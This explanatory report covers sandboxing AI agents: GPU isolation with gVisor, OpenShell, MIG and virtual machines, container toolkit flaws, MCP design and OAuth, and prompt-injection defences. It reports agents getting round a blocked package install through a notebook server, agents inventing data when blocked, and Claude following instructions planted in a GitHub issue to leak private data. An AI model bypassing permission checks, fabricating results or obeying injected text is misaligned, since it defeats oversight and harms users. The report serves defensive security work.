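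Part of the reason is speed. An agent that works with separate scripts may wait several minutes for a model to load, then hit a trivial error in the next line and have to start again. In a notebook, it can correct the one cell and continue. A scoped sandbox has some of this advantage because Gemma stays loaded between calls, but the agent cannot correct a mistake in an exposed function.

Goodfire also found that agents working with scripts leave many near-identical files, whereas a notebook keeps the code, results and notes in one document that a person can review. The company regards human review as the main limit on how many experiments agents can usefully run.

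Goodfire's strongest argument for notebooks comes from open-ended work. It gave Scribe a model of DNA, a tool that separates the model's activations into features, and a bacterium's genome, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found one, already described in a paper, that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Nobody could have written the right function for this search without knowing what it would find. Goodfire relies on examples like this and does not measure how much worse the same agents do without a notebook.

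Goodfire warns that code run through the notebook server bypasses the permission checks of coding agents such as Claude Code. It has seen agents try to install a package from the command line, get blocked, and then install it through the notebook. It recommends extra security checks or a sandbox. Seer's full sandbox takes the second approach by running the notebook on a rented machine, where an unwanted package can do much less harm.

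Goodfire reports that agents sometimes invent data when something blocks them, for example by plotting the trend they expected in a dataset they could not download. An agent restricted to too few functions might invent Gemma's activations in the same way. The server's log would help researchers catch this, because they could check it for the calls behind a reported result.

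## Putting a GPU inside the sandbox: gVisor and NVIDIA OpenShell

Some work doesn't fit a list of prepared functions because the agent has to decide what the GPU runs, so its own code needs access to the device. An agent that writes GPU kernels (short programs for the GPU, unrelated to the operating system's kernel) must compile each version, check its answers and time it on real hardware. Similarly, if the researcher in the Gemma task wants to know whether retraining removes the odd answers, the agent's script has to keep the model in GPU memory and adjust its weights thousands of times.

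### From a line of Python to the host's driver

Suppose the script multiplies two large matrices with PyTorch, a machine learning library. PyTorch calls CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computation on GPUs. Part of CUDA is a user-space library, which runs inside the script's process with only the script's permissions.

To reach the GPU, the library opens device files, which look like ordinary files but connect to a hardware driver. On Linux, /dev/nvidiactl handles general control requests, /dev/nvidia0 represents the first GPU, and /dev/nvidia-uvm manages memory shared by the CPU and GPU. The library sends requests through these files with the ioctl system call. Each call contains a request number and a block of parameters, and the driver defines what they mean.

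NVIDIA's driver runs in the host's kernel with full privileges. It reserves GPU memory for the script and sets up tables that determine which memory the script's commands can reach. It also gives the library a command queue. The library writes the multiplication there and the GPU fetches it directly, so most operations after setup need no system call.

This makes GPU programs fast but hard to supervise. A system-call filter can block a request to the driver, but it never receives the commands in the queue. Only the driver's tables and the hardware separate two programs on the same GPU.

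### gVisor: forwarding a limited set of requests

gVisor normally answers a sandbox's system calls itself. For a GPU, that would mean rewriting NVIDIA's driver, so gVisor forwards the requests instead. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes the component that does this, nvproxy. When the script makes an ioctl call, the Sentry copies the parameters into its own memory and makes the corresponding call to the host's driver. Some parameters contain a memory address or a file descriptor, which would mean something different outside the sandbox, so the Sentry translates these first.

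The sandbox gets only the three kinds of device file described above. gVisor leaves out the files for Linux's display system and those that control access to hardware partitions of a GPU. It also forwards only requests on an allowlist, which its engineers compiled by running many GPU programs. A seccomp filter around the Sentry enforces the list, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry still can't send the driver other requests. A legitimate program that needs an unlisted request fails, and gVisor has a tool that shows which request was missing.

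Translation depends on the exact layout of NVIDIA's parameters, which NVIDIA may change in any driver release. If a new driver moved an address by a few bytes, the Sentry would translate the wrong value. gVisor therefore stores the layout for each driver version it supports and requires an exact match. The supported versions follow those offered by GKE, Google's Kubernetes service. The exact-match requirement can delay security fixes, because an operator who needs a new driver also needs a gVisor release that supports it. An operator can force gVisor to run with an unsupported driver version, but the project rejects bug reports from such systems.

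NVIDIA groups its driver's functions into capabilities. gVisor allows two by default, "compute" and "utility", and the operator can add "graphics" and "video". According to gVisor's *package nvproxy*, gVisor builds the filter from the enabled capabilities, so each addition lets the sandbox send more kinds of request to the host's driver. The Gemma script doesn't need "graphics" or "video".

gVisor's GPU support has widened since its original design, *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), which excluded graphics. When gVisor (2023) demonstrated the image generator Stable Diffusion in a sandbox, its engineers had tested only some PyTorch programs on four GPU models. As in the original design, gVisor still relies on the driver and hardware to separate GPU programs from each other. It does not check the memory buffers that the GPU reads and writes directly.

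gVisor calls the slowdown negligible for programs limited by the GPU's speed but gives no measurements. The claim is plausible, since such programs make few system calls once they are running. Reading Gemma's weights from disk still goes through gVisor's slower file access.

### OpenShell: a GPU option beside a policy

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for agents, runs the whole agent, including the harness, inside the sandbox. It can use Docker, Podman (a similar container tool), Kubernetes or virtual machines. The operator adds "--gpu" when creating a sandbox and gets one GPU unless they ask for more. With Docker, the container receives the GPU's device files, and the script's requests go straight to the host's driver.

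NVIDIA's *Manage Sandboxes* explains that Docker and Podman sandboxes are assigned GPUs in rotation. This spreads the load but does not reserve a GPU for each sandbox, so two agents could share one if there are more sandboxes than GPUs. On some Windows computers with a Linux layer, the default can give a sandbox every GPU in the machine. OpenShell's memory limit covers ordinary memory, so it would not stop one agent's training script from filling the memory of a shared GPU.

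A separate policy file governs the rest of the sandbox. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes the controls:

- **Files.** Landlock lets the agent write to its working folder and the temporary folder, and read the main system folders. It can open nothing else unless the operator lists it. This is much stricter than the defaults in Claude Code and Codex. A basic set of restrictions always applies, but OpenShell may skip one of the operator's additional rules if it can't apply it. A stricter setting makes the sandbox refuse to start instead.
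- **System calls.** The agent runs without administrator rights, and seccomp blocks calls for mounting file systems, inspecting other processes and loading code into the kernel. The published list of blocked calls does not include ioctl, which GPU programs need. Nor does the guide describe anything like gVisor's filter on individual driver requests.
- **Network.** OpenShell refuses every connection until the operator names a host, a port and the program that may connect. It stores a fingerprint of that program and refuses the connection if the file later changes. Operators can also write rules for individual web requests, but by default OpenShell only logs violations and forwards the request anyway.
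- **Credentials.** As with Claude Code's masking, the agent gets a placeholder and a proxy inserts the real key only at approved addresses, so running the harness inside the sandbox does not expose the key for the model.

An operator can weaken the file rules by sharing a host folder with the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* warns that such sharing can cancel out OpenShell's controls, so Docker and Podman sandboxes do not allow it by default.

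### What changes when the sandbox gets a GPU

NVIDIA presents GPU access as leaving the sandbox's security intact. Its promotional page *What is the best way to give a sandboxed agent GPU access* (2026) claims that exposing the device relaxes no other isolation layer. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* (2026) adds that the GPU option and the policy file do not interact. The gVisor project, however, warns that each added driver capability exposes more of the host's driver, and that gVisor offers little protection against flaws in the requests it forwards.

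Both can be right, because NVIDIA is describing the rules and gVisor is describing the code that an attacker can reach. Suppose the policy hides the researcher's private keys. It still hides them after the operator adds "--gpu", but the agent's script can now send requests to a large, privileged driver. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that driver may gain control of the host's kernel and bypass the rules that hide the keys.

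NVIDIA's promotional page overstates the protection when it says that an agent "cannot escalate privileges through the GPU device". A file or network policy can't guarantee this, because it depends on the driver having no exploitable flaw. The developer guide is more careful and leaves it to the platforms underneath OpenShell, such as Docker or Kubernetes, to expose GPUs.

The narrower claim about unchanged rules also has exceptions. In June 2026, an NVIDIA engineer proposed making /proc writable in every sandbox with a GPU, to unblock OpenShell's GPU tests (Lezar, 2026). Linux uses /proc to show information about running processes and to offer some system settings. Under this proposal, adding a GPU would change the sandbox's file rules, though ordinary permissions would still protect most files in /proc because the agent has no administrator rights.

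The other exception concerns user namespaces on Kubernetes, which map the container's administrator account to an ordinary account on the host, so code that escapes has fewer rights. NVIDIA has not verified that they work with its GPU software and recommends them for clusters without GPUs. They are off by default, and an operator who wants a GPU may have to leave them off.

gVisor reduces the driver's exposure more than an OpenShell container does, because it blocks requests for features it doesn't support. It also keeps its protection against most flaws elsewhere in Linux. OpenShell offers more detailed control over which program may contact which service. Neither makes an old driver safe, and gVisor tells operators to install NVIDIA's driver updates promptly whether or not they use a sandbox.

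### Flaws in the software that connects the GPU

Like the driver, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit is privileged software. It prepares containers for GPU use by adding the device files and the libraries that match the host's driver. Early OpenShell instructions required it on the host for GPU sandboxes. While a container is starting, the toolkit does part of its work on the host with high privileges and also handles the container image, which a stranger may have made.

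Three serious flaws came to light in 2024 and 2025. The scores are NVIDIA's severity ratings on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Disclosed | Identifier | Affected layer | Score | Repaired in toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | CVE-2024-0132 | adding files while a container starts | 9.0 | 1.16.2 |
| February 2025 | CVE-2025-23359 | the same layer, after an incomplete repair | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
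| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23266 | helper programs that run on the host during start-up | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |

In the first two flaws, a crafted image could change what a file path referred to after the toolkit had checked the path but before it used it. The container could then access the host's files. In the third, a privileged helper program accepted settings from the image, and those settings could make the program run the attacker's code on the host. The security firm Wiz, which reported the first and third flaws, was most concerned about cloud services that let many customers run their own images on shared GPU servers.

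An agent in a running container would not normally be able to exploit these flaws unless it could also choose or build the image for the next container, as an agent with access to Docker can. OpenShell's file and system-call rules would not prevent this, because they restrict the agent's process and the toolkit runs before that process starts. Operators therefore need to check NVIDIA's security bulletins for the toolkit as well as the driver. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaws in the table but not necessarily any found later.

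### A whole GPU for one virtual machine

A virtual machine can move NVIDIA's driver out of the host's kernel. The host gives up control of the card and assigns it to the guest through VFIO, a Linux framework for direct device access. HYPR's *GPU Passthrough*, the manual of a small virtual machine product, lists NVIDIA, AMD and Intel cards as suitable and an IOMMU as a requirement. An IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can read and write. Red Hat's *About OpenShift sandboxed containers* describes the same principle for disks and network cards. A workload in a virtual machine can fully control one device without gaining access to the others.

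The guest's own kernel then runs the NVIDIA driver. A flaw in the driver may give the agent control of the guest, but the agent still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host.

OpenShell normally runs its virtual machines with a small program called libkrun, but on Linux those with a GPU use QEMU, the much larger program that AWS replaced with Firecracker. Despite this drawback, moving the driver into the guest probably improves security overall, because the guest would not separate the agent at all from a privileged driver left on the host. OpenShell allows only one GPU in each of these virtual machines.

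Computation hardly slows down. In *GPU Passthrough Performance* (2014), Walters, Younge and colleagues found that virtual machines under KVM reached 98 to 100% of the speed of the same system without virtualization. The GPUs they tested are long out of date, but the slowdown is small because the guest's commands go directly to the card, and that is still true. Memory and start-up are more of a problem. The host has to keep the guest's memory in place because the GPU may access it at any time, so it can't reclaim unused memory as DeepSeek does. A snapshot of the guest does not normally include the contents of the GPU, so the script has to load Gemma again after each start.

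Before the next user gets the card, the operator has to reset it and make sure its memory no longer holds the previous user's weights or data. In 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *LeftoverLocals* that one program could read data another had left in a GPU's fast local memory. On one AMD card, about 181 MB leaked for each question to a language model, enough to reconstruct the answer. The flaw also affected some Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, but not the NVIDIA cards tested.

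### One GPU divided in hardware

An agent often doesn't need a whole GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) can divide some data-centre GPUs into as many as seven instances, each with its own computing units, memory and share of the cache. An agent in one instance can't fill the memory or take the computing units of another, although the instances share the GPU's power supply and its connection to the computer.

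Turning on MIG on the 40 GB version of the A100 leaves 98 of the card's 108 groups of computing units available, a loss of 9% before any division. Gemma 2 9B at 16 bits per number takes up about 18 GB, so it fits in an instance with half the card's memory, nominally 20 GB, and 42 of the 108 groups. Two agents could then each run Gemma on the same card, with about 39% of its computing units apiece. Neither could train the whole model in its instance, because the gradients alone would need another 18 GB.

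MIG separates the GPU's hardware into instances, but if the agents run in containers, every instance uses the same driver in the host's kernel, and a flaw in that driver could affect them all. gVisor can't currently reduce this risk because it doesn't support the device files that MIG uses.

Virtual machines can share a card through NVIDIA's vGPU software. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* describes how this works on current data-centre GPUs, where one card appears to the host as several devices and each virtual machine gets one of them. Each guest runs its own driver, but the host also needs NVIDIA software to manage the shared card. This method is harder to set up than either of the others because NVIDIA does not distribute the guest driver publicly.

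| Arrangement | What users share | Performance cost | What to clear between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers on one undivided GPU | card and host driver | depends on what the others run | memory each program used |
| Whole GPU in a virtual machine | the card, but only one after another | 0–2% in the 2014 tests | the card's entire memory and settings |
| MIG instances in containers | card and host driver, but not memory or computing units | 9% of an A100's computing units, plus the limits of a fixed share | the instance's memory |

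The operator can reset a whole card between users, but not while agents in other MIG instances are using it, so clearing one instance depends more on the driver. A whole GPU in a virtual machine is the safest of the three for agents that may be hostile, or that work for customers who don't trust each other. MIG in containers is reasonable for a research group mainly worried that one agent's experiment will disrupt another's.

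### Keeping the GPU outside

If an agent only needs a model's answers, its sandbox does not need a GPU. A server elsewhere can load Gemma and accept questions over the network. The agent sends and receives text, so its code never reaches a device file or NVIDIA's driver.

Earlier releases of OpenShell gave the sandbox an address for model requests, inference.local. NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* explains that OpenShell passed requests from this address to a server chosen by the operator and added the real credential on the way. It accepted only a few types of request, such as asking for an answer or listing the available models. In version 0.1, the agent instead contacts the model provider's normal address with a placeholder credential, and the policy has to allow both the address and the program that uses it.

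The newer method requires the operator to set more of the restrictions. If a permitted address has no request rules, OpenShell lets the agent send it any web request. Ollama, one of the model servers NVIDIA suggests, can download and delete models as well as answer questions. To limit the agent to asking questions, the operator has to list the permitted requests and switch the rules from logging to blocking. If the server is on a private network, the policy should name its exact host, because OpenShell by default blocks private addresses reached through a wildcard.

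The server also needs protection, because it processes text from an untrusted agent and one agent could occupy it with long requests. Web services commonly face these problems, and limits on the length and number of requests can contain them. The restriction on research is harder to remove. Functions like Seer's can provide selected activations, but to retrain Gemma or test a GPU kernel, the agent still has to run its own code on a GPU.

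## The Model Context Protocol: how tools are exposed to an agent

Any AI application that supports MCP can use Seer's functions as tools, but an agent that calls them as a library needs Seer's own Python module. Before MCP, developers usually had to write a separate connection for each pair of application and outside system, according to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*.

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. A year later, the company donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, as TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* reports. David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky now lead the project. Working groups develop proposals, and a group of core maintainers helps decide which proposals enter the specification.

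Each revision of the protocol is named by date, and the one in force in December 2026 is 2026-07-28. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, report that the main official libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. In November, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, announced two releases a year and set the next for 30 March 2027.

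### Host application, client and server

The host application is the program the user works with, such as Claude Code or the harness in the Gemma task. It contains one client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. Suppose the researcher connects the harness to one server for Gemma and another for their notes. The Gemma server receives the arguments of the calls made to it, but not the conversation or the notes server's messages. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists this separation among the protocol's design principles and makes the host application responsible for enforcing it.

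The two servers' messages are kept separate, but information can still pass between the servers because the model reads results from both. For example, the model can copy a sentence from the notes into a call to the Gemma server.

A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions that the model can call. Resources are data with an address, such as a file or a database record, which the host application can fetch and show to the model. Prompts are templates, such as one for comparing two texts, that the user typically picks from a menu.

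### One exchange with get_embedding

The researcher first enters the Gemma server in the harness's settings. The client then sends the server a request named "tools/list". MCP's messages follow JSON-RPC, a standard for remote procedure calls in JSON, in which each request has a number and the reply repeats it. The server might answer:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
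    "tools": [{
      "name": "get_embedding",
      "description": "Returns Gemma's embedding of a text of up to 2,000 tokens.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "text": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 8000}
        },
        "required": ["text"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
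  }
}
```

The input schema describes the arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of JSON data. This schema requires a single string of at most 8,000 characters. JSON Schema can't express a limit in model tokens, so the server has to check the 2,000-token limit. The "ttlMs" field lets the client keep the list for five minutes before requesting it again.

The harness adds the definition to the text that the model receives. If the model wants an embedding of "hello world", it produces the tool's name and the argument, and the client builds the rest of the message:

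```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_embedding",
    "arguments": {"text": "hello world"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "gemma-study", "version": "1.0"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks the argument, runs Gemma and replies. As before, the numbers are invented and most are left out:

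```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "{\"embedding\": [0.0132, -0.0871, 0.2045]}"}
    ],
    "structuredContent": {"embedding": [0.0132, -0.0871, 0.2045]},
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The embedding appears twice because older clients can read only the text version. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends this duplication, which means sending about 72 KB twice for a full embedding.

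If the text is too long, the server returns an ordinary result with the error flag set:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "The text has 2,316 tokens. The limit is 2,000."}
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The client should pass this message to the model, which can shorten the text and try again. If the call is to a tool that doesn't exist, the reply has an "error" field and a numeric code instead of a result. The client may show the model this error too, but the model is less likely to be able to fix it.

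A server can also reply that it needs more information, such as a username. The client gets the answer from the user and repeats the call with the answer attached.

### What the model reads and what a program checks

The specification leaves it to the host application to decide exactly what the model receives. The table shows the usual arrangement.

| Field | The model | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | reads it and copies it into the call | the server rejects a name it doesn't know |
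| Description | reads it to decide when to use the tool | no standard check of whether it is true |
| Input schema | reads it | the server checks arguments against it |
| Arguments | writes them | the server checks them, and the client should show them to the user |
| Annotations, such as "read-only" | depends on the host application | the client must distrust them unless it trusts the server |
| Request number and version | does not normally receive them | client and server use them to match and interpret messages |
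| Text of the result | reads it | programs can check its form, but not reliably its meaning |
| Structured result | depends on the host application | the client should check it if the tool has an output schema |

Schemas work well for catching missing or malformed arguments, but they do little to constrain what a string contains. Tool descriptions and the text of results are both strings that the model reads, and the next section describes how attackers use them.

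The specification requires servers to check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. It only recommends that host applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and let a person refuse a call. The stricter duties thus fall on the server, which is often the part the user knows least about. The protocol does not enforce these duties, and a server that ignores them can still exchange valid messages.

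### Local and remote servers

The host application normally starts a local server as a process on the user's computer. The client writes messages to the process's standard input and reads replies from its standard output, so developers call this transport stdio. Nate Barbettini of Arcade.dev, a company that sells MCP software, told TechTarget that the early design drew heavily on a protocol that code editors use on a single machine.

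A remote server receives the same kinds of message over HTTP. Until July 2026, the client and server began with a handshake, and the server usually gave the client a session ID. Later requests then had to reach the machine that stored the session. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* describes this requirement as a serious obstacle to running MCP in the company's cloud. The current revision of the protocol removes the handshake and the session. Each request contains everything needed to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer.

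The "_meta" field is ordinary readable text and proves nothing about the sender, although an engineer quoted by TechTarget considers the new form more secure because the details travel in that field. Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, part of the official Python library's documentation, warns that a server's name for itself is also unverified, so programs shouldn't use it for security decisions.

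HTTP requests also carry the method and the tool's name in headers, outside the JSON message. A gateway, a program that controls traffic to a group of servers, can then allow get_embedding and block another tool without reading the whole message. The server must reject a request if its headers and body don't match. Otherwise a client could get a blocked tool past the gateway by putting a permitted tool's name in the header.

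| | Local server over stdio | Remote server over HTTP |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | the host application | the server's operator |
| Whose permissions it has | the user's, unless something confines it | those of the account the operator chose |
| How it gets credentials | from its environment | a token with each request, plus its own credentials for other services |
| What a faulty server can damage | the user's files and accounts | the operator's systems, and any account the user has connected |

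A server's permissions matter more than its transport. If the researcher runs the Gemma server on their own workstation, it can read the same private keys and documents they can. If it runs on a rented GPU machine, it can't open those files, though it still receives all the text the agent sends it. A server that uses HTTP can also run on the user's own computer and have local permissions.

MCP standardizes the messages but does not sandbox the server. Under the protocol, the Gemma server does not receive the conversation, but its process can still open any file and contact any address that the operating system allows. To restrict this access, a user can, for example, have the host application start a local server inside a container, because standard input and output still work across that boundary. Claude Code's command sandbox does not cover local MCP servers, so its users have to set up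 this isolation themselves.

Without sessions, a server that has to remember something between calls, such as a steering direction, gives the model a handle for it. The handle is a name that the model passes back in later calls. Anyone who sees a handle can copy it, so the server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use what the handle refers to. If the server has no login, the handle works like a password, so it should be hard to guess and should expire.

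### How a client obtains a token

Authorization is optional in MCP. A remote server that holds anything valuable needs a login, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases it on OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with" buttons. Local stdio servers don't use this procedure.

Suppose a university puts the Gemma server online for its researchers.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with status 401 and points to a document about its login arrangements. It should also name the scopes the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as "embeddings:read".
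2. The document names an authorization server, which is the service that handles logins and issues tokens. The client fetches that service's own description and records its identity.
3. The client identifies itself. The preferred method is to give a web address where the authorization server can find a description of the client.
4. The client creates a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The link contains a scrambled form of the secret, the scopes and, in a field called "resource", the address of the Gemma server.
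5. The user logs in and agrees. The browser returns to the client with a one-time code and, in most cases, the authorization server's identity. If the identity doesn't match the one recorded earlier, the client stops, so that it doesn't hand the code to the wrong service.
6. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token, again naming the Gemma server. A thief who intercepted only the code could not do this.
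7. The client attaches the token to every request. The Gemma server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for the Gemma server.

The client keeps the token and sends it in an HTTP header, outside the JSON message, so the token doesn't have to be shown to the model or placed in the sandbox where generated code runs.

The "resource" field binds the token to one server. On his site, den.dev, Delimarsky compares it to a shipping label and describes the attack it prevents. A malicious server poses as a travel service and sends the client to the real service's authorization server. Without the field, the client gets a valid token and gives it to the impostor, which uses it to read the user's data at the real service. The field prevents this by binding the token to the impostor's address, so the real service refuses it. This works only if the authorization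 server supports the field and the real service checks which server the token is for.

For the same reason, a server must not pass the token on. Suppose the Gemma server needs a file from the university's storage service and forwards the researcher's token. The storage service might treat the request as coming from the Gemma server, or trust the token as though the Gemma server had already checked it. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance calls this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Anyone who stole a token that works at both services could also use it at both. The Gemma server should instead obtain a separate token for the storage service, with only the rights it needs there.

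A chain of this kind can involve several organizations. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the user, the host application, its clients, the MCP servers, the authorization servers and the services behind them. The token rules cover each link separately, and none of them guarantees that the Gemma server uses its own access rights at the storage service only to do what the researcher asked.

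### Access to a server and permission for one action

A valid token lets the client use the server, and the token's scopes limit which kinds of operation the client may request. If a client whose token has only the "embeddings:read" scope calls a tool that deletes stored activations, the server should return status 403 and name the missing scope. The client can then ask the user for a token with more rights. A server may also omit from its tool list any tools that the caller's scopes don't allow.

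Even a token with the right scope doesn't show that the user wants a particular deletion. The researcher may have granted "activations:write" so that the agent could tidy up its own results, but the agent may then try to delete a colleague's, and the token is valid for both. OAuth doesn't provide a check for this, but the server can reject the call if it knows who owns each file, and the host application can show the user the exact arguments before the call runs.

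An agent's rights also tend to accumulate, because the specification has a client request its earlier scopes again whenever it asks for a new one, so that it doesn't lose them. An agent that needed write access once can therefore keep it for the rest of a long task. This spares the user repeated logins, but an operator who wants tighter control has to issue tokens that expire quickly or keep dangerous tools on a separate server.

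### Calling tools from code

When a model calls MCP tools directly, the definitions of all available tools usually go into its context first, and so does each result after a call. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that fetches a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer record in Salesforce. The model reads the transcript in the first result and must write it out again in the second call. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens.

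In 2025, *Code Mode*, written by Varda and Pai for the network company Cloudflare, proposed a different method, and Anthropic published a similar proposal. The host application turns each tool into a function in a programming language. The model writes a program that calls the functions, and a sandbox runs it. Each call still goes through an MCP client to the server, but the result returns to the program, and the model receives only what the program prints.

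The method suits get_embedding, whose long results would otherwise fill the model's context. An agent that wants to know how much a pronoun changes Gemma's representation of a sentence could write:

```python
a = get_embedding(text="The doctor said he was late.")
b = get_embedding(text="The doctor said she was late.")
print(similarity(a["embedding"], b["embedding"]))
```

Both embeddings stay in the sandbox, and the model reads one number.

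Varda and Pai found that agents could handle more tools, and more complex ones, in this form. They suggest this may be because models have learned from an enormous amount of real code but from few examples of tool calls, most of them artificial. They do not claim to have tested this explanation.

### How large the saving is

Anthropic gives an example in which token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000, which it calls a saving of 98.7% in time and cost. It describes no test behind these numbers and doesn't name the model, the tools or the number of runs. The figure applies to an agent that has a very large set of tools but needs only a few of them. An agent with get_embedding as its only tool would have almost no definitions to leave out.

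Time and cost also don't fall in proportion to the number of tokens. The agent has to look through the available functions, write a program and wait for it to run. Providers also usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads.

AIMultiple's *Code execution with MCP* reports the company's own comparison, in which total token use fell by 77.4%, from 775,000 to 175,000, even though the model wrote 2.2 times as many tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the total cost falls by about 73%.

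The saving in AIMultiple's test came mostly from loading fewer tokens of repeated tool definitions. Direct calling loaded about 15,400 tokens of definitions each time, and the code method about 3,300. At those rates, the definitions loaded over about 50 model calls account for nearly all the tokens read under either method. The real difference in cost may be smaller, because many providers charge less for repeated text, which is partly why the MCP specification calls for servers to list tools in a fixed order.

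An operator can avoid much of that repetition without running any code. Anthropic mentions a search tool that lets the model find and load only the definitions it needs. Cloudflare combines search with code. According to Cloudflare TV's *Code Mode*, an agent can reach more than 2,500 functions of the company's own interface through two tools that take up roughly 1,000 tokens. Those tokens are used before the agent starts work, and each search adds more.

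Large intermediate results are a better reason to use code, because a search tool doesn't reduce them. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compared the two methods on ten MCP servers and also found that using code saved a lot of tokens and time.

### The sandbox that code execution requires

With the code method, the model writes a program that some computer has to run, whereas with direct calls it can only name a tool and supply arguments. Anthropic acknowledges that running the program requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct calls do not need. Seer's library has the same requirement.

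Cloudflare runs the programs in Dynamic Workers. These use isolates, which are separate memory areas inside V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Nordic APIs' *How Code Mode Builds on MCP for Agent Tooling* explains that a program in an isolate can reach outside only through the connections Cloudflare gives it. An isolate is much lighter than a microVM but has no kernel of its own, so its protection depends heavily on V8 having no exploitable flaw. Cloudflare (2026) turns the method on by default in its MCP portals, which combine several servers behind one address, and keeps credentials out of the model's context.

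For the Gemma task, the sandbox needs only a connection to the MCP client. The client should stay outside the sandbox, hold the access tokens, and treat each call as if the model had made it directly. A quota on calls matters more when a program makes them, since it can make thousands in a loop. Asking the user to approve the program once is a weak substitute for checking each call, because the arguments may depend on data the program hasn't read yet.

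Moving data through code has mixed effects on security. Hidden instructions in a transcript can't mislead the model if the transcript never enters its context. But a program can copy private notes from one server to another without the model or the user seeing them. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* describes this as moving trust boundaries from fixed schemas into code that the model writes.

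Anthropic recommends the method partly for privacy, since intermediate results stay in the sandbox by default. But the model writes the program, so it can have the program print them all. For stronger protection, Anthropic suggests that the client replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model can read them, then restore the real values when a later call needs them. The client can also apply fixed rules about which server's data may go to which other server. These rules apply to every call that passes through the client, but a program with another route to the network can bypass them.

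## Security failures at MCP tools and the defences against them

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can do on one machine, but an MCP call often takes effect elsewhere, in an account that the user connected on purpose. For example, if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send private data in a plausible message, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

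### A leak made of permitted calls

Suppose the researcher in the Gemma task keeps the analysis code in a public GitHub repository and unpublished results in a private one. The harness connects to GitHub's MCP server with a token for the researcher's account. The researcher asks the agent to look through the public repository's issues. These are bug reports and requests that anyone can write, and a stranger has planted instructions in one of them.

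| Step | What moves | Where it goes | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the stranger's issue | from the public repository to the model | the researcher asked for the issues |
| 2 | a request to read the private repository | from the model to GitHub | the token covers both repositories |
| 3 | the unpublished results | from the private repository to the model | their owner may read them |
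| 4 | a pull request (a proposed change) containing the results | from the model to the public repository | the owner may publish there |

Running the agent's code in a Firecracker microVM with no network connection would not prevent the leak, because the harness makes the calls from outside the microVM, to a permitted server, with a valid token and well-formed arguments. The leak requires an agent that can read strangers' text, read private data and publish, so removing any one of these abilities stops it.

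### Instructions hidden in tool results

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrate this leak on test repositories. They asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at a public repository's issues. Claude followed text planted in an issue and opened a public pull request that revealed the user's salary, plans to move abroad and private projects. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users choose "Always Allow".

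The attack exploited no bug in GitHub's server, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also points out. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub cannot fix the problem by patching the server. It recommends a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, which would block step 2. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but its reasoning does not depend on the product.

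A token that covers only the public repository achieves much the same result, because GitHub itself refuses the request in step 2. GitHub (2026) describes how its MCP server handles two kinds of personal token. With the older kind, the server hides the tools that the token's scopes do not allow. With the newer, fine-grained kind, it shows every tool and relies on GitHub's API to refuse forbidden calls. A narrow token does not help when the task needs both repositories.

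In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced two filters for incoming text. One is on by default and removes invisible characters, hidden HTML and other text that a person reading the page would not see, but it does not remove visible instructions. The other, lockdown mode, is optional. In public repositories, it withholds from the agent any text written by someone without permission to change the code. The agent would then never receive the stranger's issue, but it also could not help with bug reports from the public, which may be the reason for using the agent.

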